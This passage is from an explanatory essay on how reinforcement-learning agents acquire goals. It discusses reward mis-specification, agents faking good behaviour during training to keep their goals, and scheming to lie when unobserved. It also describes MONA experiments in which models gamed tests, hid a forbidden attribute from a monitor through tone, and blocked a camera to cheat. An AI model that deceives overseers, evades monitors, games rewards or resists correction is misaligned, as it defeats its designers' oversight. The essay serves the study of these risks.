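The situation is worse if designers write the value of a means into the reward rule, because further learning then reinforces the mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that even a small error of this kind can be enough to cause misalignment. We can picture its three-state example as a program that orders cakes for an office.

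Most of the time the program waits for the bakery's phone line to open. The line has a 1 percent chance of opening at each step, so the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Making the call reduces the program's reward by 1. If the program completes the order, it receives a reward of 100, the cake's value to the office, and then the wait starts again. It can also stay on the line for any number of steps, losing 1 per step. The program should maximise its average reward per step.

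A full round takes 102 steps on average: 100 of waiting, one on the phone and one with the cake. If the program always completes its orders, the office gets

$$\frac{100 - 1}{102} = \frac{99}{102} \approx 0.97 \text{ per step}$$

Suppose the designer reasons that every cake begins with a phone call, and gives the program a reward of 5 for each step on the line instead of a penalty of 1. Completing orders now yields an average reward of $(100 + 5)/102$, or about 1.03 per step, while staying on the line yields 5. So the program phones the bakery once and never hangs up. By the office's own measure, it now scores −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

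The designer doesn't have to be so generous. Any payment above about 0.99 per step makes staying on the line the best policy, so a payment of 1 would do. Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of reward and value:

$$\hat r(s) = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the one the agent receives. $V_*$ is how much more reward an agent can expect from a state than it would collect at the average rate, and $\beta$ is the share of value in the mixture. In the office, being on the phone line is worth about 97 more than waiting, because a cake is one step away. With $\beta$ at 3 percent, each step on the line gives about 1.9 more reward than a step of waiting. Completing orders averages only about 1.0 more than waiting, so the program stays on the line. It begins to do this when $\beta$ is just above 2 percent.

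Two features of the environment make the program's behavior so sensitive to a mistake in the reward. The program has to wait 100 steps for the next cake, so it can't return often to the state with the high reward. It can also stay as long as it likes in a state that has a high value but a true reward well below average. If the line were always open, a round would take three steps and earn an average of 35, even with the mistaken payment, so the program would finish its orders. If the bakery cut off every call after one step, the program couldn't collect the payment by staying on the line.

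The theorem applies to value that someone has written into the reward, not to value the agent has learned for itself. Suppose the program receives the true reward and has learned that being on the line is worth 97 more than waiting. If it stays on the line, its predicted value doesn't rise. Its reward is −1 per step and the average is 0.97, so its TD error is about −1.97 at every step. If it completes the order, the rise in value exactly offsets this and the error is 0. So a high learned value draws the agent to the phone but doesn't keep it there. Whether shaping is safe likewise depends on whether it rewards the level of a value or the change in it.

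Designers can make this mistake unintentionally, because many reward rules are learned from human choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. When people choose between two short recordings of behaviour, standard methods assume that they compare only the reward within each recording. If people also consider what each recording will lead to, the reward learned from comparing single steps is the value function, plus or minus a constant. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that learned the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward of this kind. It had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung.

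They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Treatment starts by asking patients to delay washing for a minute, then for longer. A reward function learned from therapists' choices may give the program reward for each short delay, but a cured patient brings no more reward, so the program would earn the most by keeping patients at one minute forever. But the theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work.

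### How far ahead an acquired goal reaches

In most training, the reward depends only on what happens within a limited period, called an episode. In a 2023 report on AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether an agent's goals will extend past the episode. An agent trained to collect gold coins might want coins in the current episode, or as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith calls the second kind of goal a *beyond-episode goal*. Such a goal matters for safety because it gives the agent a reason to behave well during training, so that it isn't changed and can pursue the goal later.

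One reason to expect these goals is that goals don't normally have a time limit. Someone who gets five minutes for a maths problem may still care about the answer afterwards. Similarly, in Byrnes's account, a person learns to like the thought of eating cake from cakes that were seconds away, but the concept has no date, so it can later motivate them to order a cake for next week. How far ahead they plan then depends on which actions and outcomes their world model can connect, not on how long they had to wait when they learned to like cake. An agent may also measure time in steps or words instead of hours, in which case a limit learned in training might not correspond to any fixed period in the outside world.

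The main reason to doubt it is that training doesn't reward anything that happens after the episode, and penalises an agent that gives up present reward for later results. Carlsmith imagines a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the maths problem some day. It would get no points, and training would weaken whatever led to the letter.

But this pressure exists only if an agent faces such choices during training. Suppose an agent can take one coin now or leave it and find three in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode takes the coin. One that wants coins over all time leaves it and loses a point, so training corrects it. If no such choice comes up, both agents collect the same coins and get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either one. An agent can then learn the wrong time limit for its goal, just as agents in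 CoinRun learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

Designers can add such choices on purpose. Carlsmith thinks this could work well while a model doesn't know that it is in training. Once it knows, a model that wants coins over all time might take the single coin to avoid correction, so designers could no longer tell from its choice what it wants.

Carlsmith also considers whether training might lengthen an agent's horizon because an agent with distant aims would try harder to score well. But training works by small changes, each of which has to improve the reward. As an analogy, he imagines a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, and doubts that tiny adjustments to the man's brain could make him devoted to the distant future. He doesn't rule it out, since evolution also produced the eye in small steps.

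Redwood Research adds that even an agent that cares only about its current episode may look far ahead if it believes the episode is long. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, which could be one conversation or months of work. Redwood also suggests that long-term goals may win out when an agent reflects on what it wants, because an agent that wants reward right now has little reason to preserve that desire. Carlsmith is more cautious, noting that many thoughtful people still choose to focus on the near future and that an AI may be able to do difficult work without ever reflecting on its goals in this way.

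### What training history reveals

Some of what a simple agent will come to want is predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with a different target. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes that each held two objects and recorded which one it went to. Many of the objects were new to the agent.

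The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. The agents kept their goals from the first stage through the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second target.

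Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a model inspired by theories of animal learning. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the target's value to a fixed level. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, the target's features share the increase equally. Suppose that level is 10 and all values start at 0.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
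|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

In the third row, the black cross is already worth 5 when the second stage starts, because the agent values crosses. Only 5 remains to be shared, so black gets 2.5. This is another example of blocking, though nobody designed the network to produce it. If this agent later chooses between a red ring and a black ring, it will prefer the red one, although its most recent training rewarded black. If the two stages were reversed, it would prefer the black one.

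The full model lets some features gain value faster than others and allows training on one feature to affect another. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, but it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. The order of the stages made a real difference, but it mattered much less than what the agent had trained on, and a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well.

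It is harder to predict which features will gain value fastest. In these mazes, shape usually counted for more than colour. Colour counted for more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Both teams used the same training algorithm. The model also requires a list of the features an agent might value, which is easy to write for coloured shapes, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

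For now, we can predict the kinds of concept that are likely to earn credit. These are concepts that are present whenever the reward comes, that the agent's network learns easily, and that the agent has early or uses in many tasks. Anyone who looked at CoinRun before the experiment could have named the coin, the wall behind it and the right-hand side as candidates. But Langosco and colleagues had to run further tests to find out that the agent was moving right and not looking for a wall.

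## Steering the goals an agent acquires

Designers can influence which concepts receive credit, even if they can't list everything an agent might come to want. They write the reward rule and decide how long the agent's values keep adjusting to it. They can also change how the agent stores those values, how far ahead training makes it look, and what it thinks about while it learns.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

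Most reward rules in machine learning depend only on what an agent does and what happens as a result. Byrnes calls these *behaviorist* rewards. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity is an example, because what surprises an agent depends on what it expected. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that a powerful AI with a behaviorist reward will end up scheming, meaning it will pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do things its designers would forbid.

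His reason is that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an office program can lie about having checked an order. The lie saves it effort worth 2, and its designers subtract 10 whenever they catch it, so a lie is worth −8 if caught and 2 if missed. If the program predicts reward by adding up the values of concepts, it can fit these rewards perfectly by giving "I am lying" a value of 2 and "they catch me" a value of −10. It will then lie whenever it estimates the chance of getting caught at below 20 percent. More inspections would make it lie less often, but lying itself would still have a value of 2.

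A less perceptive program might behave better. If it had no concept of getting caught, and its designers caught half of its lies, it would learn that a lie is worth −3 on average and stop lying. So the same reward rule can work for a simple agent and fail for a more capable one. Byrnes fears that an AI that learns to break small rules unseen will go on to break large ones, for example by secretly copying itself onto the internet.

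He contrasts this with a thought experiment about himself. An all-powerful being offers him a button that will put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from getting HIV. Nobody will ever know, and he presses it. The offers get worse every day, until the button would destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, although he would not be punished for pressing it. In his account, just thinking about the aliens' suffering triggers a negative reward, as real and immediate as a stubbed toe, whereas the office program gets no such negative reward for a lie that nobody discovers.

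This raises the interface problem again, because nothing in the brainstem encodes "alien". Byrnes suggests that the brainstem has rough detectors for human faces, voices and touch. When they respond, a predictor learns which thoughts go with the presence of a person. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but keeps responding to thoughts. People therefore learn compassion in the presence of others and don't unlearn it when the others leave. Without this pause in learning, the brain would gradually learn that harming an absent friend doesn't matter. Fear needs similar protection, since someone who knows a big spider is nearby shouldn't feel safe after closing their eyes.

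Two of Byrnes's readers doubted that social drives explain so much. One guessed that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing the button, and thought that most good behaviour comes from needing other people and from fear of getting caught. The other noted that for most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes agrees that callousness is common. He uses compassion only to show that some reward rule can make an agent care about others when it gains nothing from doing so. A rule that failed as often as human compassion does would not make a powerful AI safe. A reward that depends on thoughts is not necessarily safe either, and Byrnes believes that curiosity, for example, makes the problem worse.

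### Approval reward

The social drive that Byrnes has studied most closely in this connection is *approval reward*, described in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). When two people are paying attention to each other, each feels good if the other seems pleased and bad if the other seems displeased. The reward extends to imagined reactions, so a person can take pride in following a rule when alone. Byrnes guesses that approval reward occurs thousands of times a day. An ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have this effect. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to want people to notice when it followed the rules, and to break the rules when nobody was looking.

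Byrnes also uses approval reward to explain long-range planning. An 18-year-old who hopes to become a doctor in 15 years has to take a chemistry class now, and someone who wants a car in three months has to start saving now. Byrnes thinks they are almost always motivated by the immediate pride they feel when they tell their friends about the plan or imagine their friends' reaction. This fits the nauseous customer, who phoned the bakery because she liked to think of herself as sensible. But "almost always" seems too strong, since on Byrnes's own account the customer could order a cake just because she likes the thought of eating it.

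The explanation brings Byrnes closer to Schmied, who thinks that people plan because planning is normal or suits the person they want to be. If either is right, people should struggle to carry out a long plan that everyone they admire looks down on. Byrnes gives the example of taking a well-paid job to give the money to charity. He says that most people who hear of such a plan assume the person really wants the money or status. The practice became more common over the past decade, probably because a community formed that admires it. An AI without approval reward would not have this difficulty and could follow a plan purely for its results, even one that most people would be ashamed of.

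Byrnes's highest research priority is the study of human social drives. He says neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards, but practically none on what it finds rewarding. He has several doubts about building approval reward into an AI. Researchers don't know exactly how it works in people, and people also grow up with human bodies, at human speed and among other humans, as an AI might not. It would be hard to know how strong to make the drive, and strength matters because people whose drives are extremely strong or weak tend to have serious problems. A drive that worked in tests might later attach to the wrong things, so that an AI felt compassion for other AIs but not for people. Developers might also leave the drive out if it made their systems less competitive.

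### When to stop correcting an agent's values

A person who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala updates their world model but still wants the same things, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. An AI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but its designers could pause the process that changes its desires.

They might want to because each correction brings the agent's values closer to the reward rule, including the rule's mistakes. Byrnes calls too much correction *over-sculpting*. For example, if human praise is part of the reward, an AI might eventually learn to force people to praise it by kidnapping their families. Too little correction, or *under-sculpting*, leaves the agent with stray goals, as with the CoinRun agent that ran to the right and ignored the coin.

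The simplest remedy for over-sculpting is to stop all corrections after a certain time. This could have preserved part of the designers' goal in the earlier robot that at first valued both the rubbish in the bin and its own reward, then slowly came to want only the reward. But it would not have helped the robot that understood reward before it could recognise a bin, because that robot wanted only reward from the start. Byrnes thinks many cases are like this one. He expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the annoyance people show when they catch someone is easy to observe.

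He therefore looks at ways to stop only some corrections. In a plan he published in 2023, designers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the AI's world model and set its value very high by hand. They would then keep this value from fading and any other desire from becoming as strong. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, proposed a similar plan in 2022. This approach avoids the question of which concept receives credit, provided designers can find the right concept.

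Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about this plan. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, which can conflict in a new situation. For example, talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith fits some of what people mean by "helpful" and conflicts with the rest. Someone who has to decide can think about the case from several angles and notice how each one feels, which draws on their innate drives. An AI with one desire set by hand has no such drives, so it might form a preference almost at random, or find every option bad and do nothing. Byrnes adds that "human flourishing" seems like a safer goal than it is. The answer always seems right because when people ask whether something counts as flourishing, they are partly asking whether it seems good to them.

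One reader replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral questions, using intuitions they acquired from human writing and later training. Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply in his essay, arguing that strange scenarios aren't new to a model trained on a lot of science fiction in the way that the modern world would be new to an ancient Egyptian. But he conceded to the reader that he may have been thinking about people's confidence in such concepts "kinda wrong". Another reader pointed out that an AI can have over-sculpting and under-sculpting at the same time, so designers can't count on finding an amount of correction that avoids both.

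### Agents that protect their goals

An agent may also stop the corrections itself. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes. An AI that understood how it learns could likewise avoid experiences that would give it desires it doesn't want. It might also be able to change its own learning rate, which a person can't do.

Any agent with goals for the distant future has a reason to protect those goals from change. Byrnes imagines a man who is years into a project to prevent nuclear war and is offered a drug that would make him content with the world exactly as it is. He refuses because the project would suffer if he stopped caring about it. The same reasoning would help an AI keep a good goal despite errors in its reward, but it would also help an AI keep a bad goal that its designers want to correct. For example, Carlsmith's coin-loving model takes the single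 coin so that training won't change its goal.

Byrnes considers this a very strong tendency but not an inevitable one, because people often welcome changes in what they want. He thinks approval reward is the reason. People want desires that their friends would admire, and their friends may admire being able to change one's mind. One reader was less hopeful, and suggested that most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. If so, a more capable AI would be harder to correct, and designers would do better to correct it before it understands how training affects it.

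### A separate value for each drive

A single value doesn't show why a plan is attractive. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, a post from 2021, Byrnes proposed that an AI should predict the reward from each of its drives separately. Each predictor learns from its own TD error, and the agent adds up the predictions when it compares plans:

$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s), \qquad V(s) = \sum_i w_i V_i(s)$$

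Here $r_i$ is the reward from drive $i$, $V_i$ is the prediction of future reward from that drive, and $w_i$ is a weight the designers set. If every weight is 1, the agent makes the same choices as it would with a single value. But designers can now see which drive makes a plan attractive and change the weights while the agent is running.

Suppose the office program has three drives and is choosing between two plans.

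| Plan | Following instructions | Curiosity | Praise | Total | Total with curiosity at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the cake | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Read about the history of cake | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

When the drives have equal weights, the program spends the afternoon reading because of its curiosity, as the table shows. When its designers halve the weight of curiosity, it orders the cake instead.

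An agent with a single value could take much longer to change. Byrnes imagines that an alien removes someone's desire for the respect of people they admire. The person keeps making jokes at first, but feels nothing when people laugh and eventually stops. Months later they also stop watching football, which they had only followed to fit in with their friends. The old value fades gradually from the things that had depended on it. With separate predictors, designers could set one predictor's weight to zero, and all plans would lose that part of their appeal at once. Habits would take longer to change, so a joke might still occur to the agent, but the thought of telling it would no longer be attractive.

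One reader objected that an agent that plans with a model of the world would adjust immediately anyway. Others pointed out that machine learning already has a similar method, *successor features*. Like the related successor representation, this method makes predictions that depend on the agent's past behaviour. If the program always spends its afternoons reading, it will predict little reward for following instructions in the afternoon, partly because it never follows them then. New weights can improve its next choice, but its predictions won't match its new behaviour until it relearns them.

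The method adds little computation, since a large network needs hardly any more to produce 20 values than one. Byrnes thinks the brain does something similar, and that this is how nausea can immediately make a plan to eat cake less attractive.

But the predictions cover only the questions that designers thought of in advance, so Byrnes calls them "ersatz interpretability", a poor imitation of real understanding. If a plan scores 9 for praise, the designers still don't know whether the AI intends to earn the praise or extort it. The predictions may also be wrong for a plan unlike any the agent has tried. In Byrnes's account, the part of the brain that produces thoughts is in effect searching for ones that score well, and some score well only because the predictors overrate them. A more capable planner would find more of these overrated thoughts.

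Changing a very capable agent's weights is also difficult because, if the agent protects its goals, it has a reason to keep its designers away from the weights. Byrnes compares changing the weights to turning a car's steering wheel, where the wheels must respond instantly, but a car has no goals to protect.

### Rewarding each step by a forecast

In ordinary reinforcement learning, value passes back from outcomes to earlier steps, which is how a phone call can take on some of the value of a cake. An agent can also learn in this way to set up a trick now that will pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

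$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking that action in state $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what actually happens, and the agent gets no credit for anything that happens after the current step.

The forecast is a kind of reward shaping. It serves the same purpose as the ideal potential in the earlier cake example, which let an agent that looked only one step ahead make the right choice. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the forecast equals the value of the next state under the best policy, the agent will find a best policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. A bad potential in ordinary shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but an agent trained under MONA depends on the overseer's foresight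 because it doesn't learn from later outcomes.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but its instructions didn't ask whether they covered the whole problem. Suppose thorough tests score 0.8 and the code then scores 0.5, while very easy tests score 0.7 and the code then scores 1. Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total is higher, at 1.7 rather than 1.3. MONA counts only the test score at the first step, so it favours the thorough tests. The models behaved this way in practice. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training produced higher measured scores than MONA but worse code, as judged by separate tests that the models weren't given.

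This result depends on the overseer preferring the better step at least slightly. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, the podcast host Filan asked Lindner, who worked on MONA, what would happen if easy and thorough tests scored the same. Lindner replied that training wouldn't push the model toward either, so its choice would depend on its initial habits. He thought the scoring model probably had some preference for thorough tests despite its instructions. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. However, ordinary training used the same scoring model and still led to easy tests, so this preference alone can't explain why MONA's result was different.

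In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten version. The researchers made the right answer match the applicant's nationality every time, but match their finances only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model given ordinary training did better than it could have without knowing nationality, yet its average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. It had learned to hide the information in its tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

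This is also a warning about rewards that depend on thoughts. The monitor read everything the model wrote, including its reasoning, and still missed what the model was doing. But the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the published results for a neural network. After ordinary training, the agent cheated this way 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA and a perfect forecast, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9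 percent of the time.

A real overseer's forecasts won't be perfect, so Heath also tried forecasts that a program had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have trained long enough to learn either the task or how to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned forecasts are safe.

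The results depend heavily on how the overseer makes the forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten loan application by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and then checking the result, the hidden signals came back. A prediction market could have the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it. Filan said the danger arises when an overseer can foresee that a plan will appear to end well but not that it uses bad means. An overseer who could not foresee the apparent success, or who also foresaw the bad means, would not approve the plan. Lindner agreed that this could happen with a prediction market but thought it was otherwise unlikely.

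MONA also does not prevent single-step tricks, such as flattering the overseer, and the agent still has a reason to manipulate the forecast itself. An agent that wants its grader's approval, like those in the previous section, could want it just as much under MONA. MONA also does not remove goals that the agent acquired before this training.

The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. He notes that Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and that many surprising openings make sense to people once they look about ten moves ahead. He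 suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's forecasts and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects a considerable gain, because he can often recognise a good research proposal he wouldn't have come up with himself.

Byrnes is more sceptical of methods that try to do without long-range goals, because he argues that an AI has to care about the future to be effective. With MONA, the overseer has to supply the foresight. For the cake order, the overseer would have to know that phoning a bakery is a good step, whereas Byrnes's customer can work this out for herself. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating. They intended it for later systems whose strategies people can't follow.

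### Teaching reasons as well as cases

Designers can also try to influence which concepts an agent uses to decide how to act. If they reward a model for behaving well in a set of similar cases, credit may go to anything the cases have in common, including that they look like a test. A reason such as "people need to be able to trust what I tell them" applies to many situations that look nothing alike.

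In the comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the reader who pointed to Claude Opus's moral reasoning argues that people, too, get much of their morality from ideas that others have put into words, and then use reasoning to extend feelings such as compassion to new cases. The reader's example is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Very few people had such ideas before the 18th century, but some now feel them strongly after enough exposure. The reader wants designers to find a way to do the same for an AI, so that it cares about moral ideas as well as knowing them.

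Byrnes replied that such ideas still draw on innate drives, in this case mostly compassion. People don't campaign for causes that appeal to no innate drive, such as making trees have an even number of leaves. He also thinks that people absorb culture because their drives make them want to, especially from people they admire. If he is right, a reason changes what someone wants only when it connects with something they already care about. Teaching reasons to an AI without social drives might then give it a good knowledge of morality but no desire to act on it.

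But the brain account may not apply to language models. Byrnes agrees that they absorb culture by learning to predict text. A model might therefore act on a moral reason because the people it imitates do, without any innate drive that makes the reason attractive. Byrnes accepts that today's models often act as if they had something like approval reward, which he thinks comes from imitating people. He says he can't judge whether this will last as models become more powerful. He expects future models to depend more on reinforcement learning and less on human writing.

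Experimenters could test whether a model has learned a reason or only the behaviour that usually goes with it. The test would resemble the experiments that changed the value of food to distinguish a rat's goals from its habits. They could train a model to leave a colleague's files alone because the colleague needs them, and then tell it that the colleague wants the files deleted. The model should delete them if it has learned the reason, but still refuse if it has learned only the behaviour.
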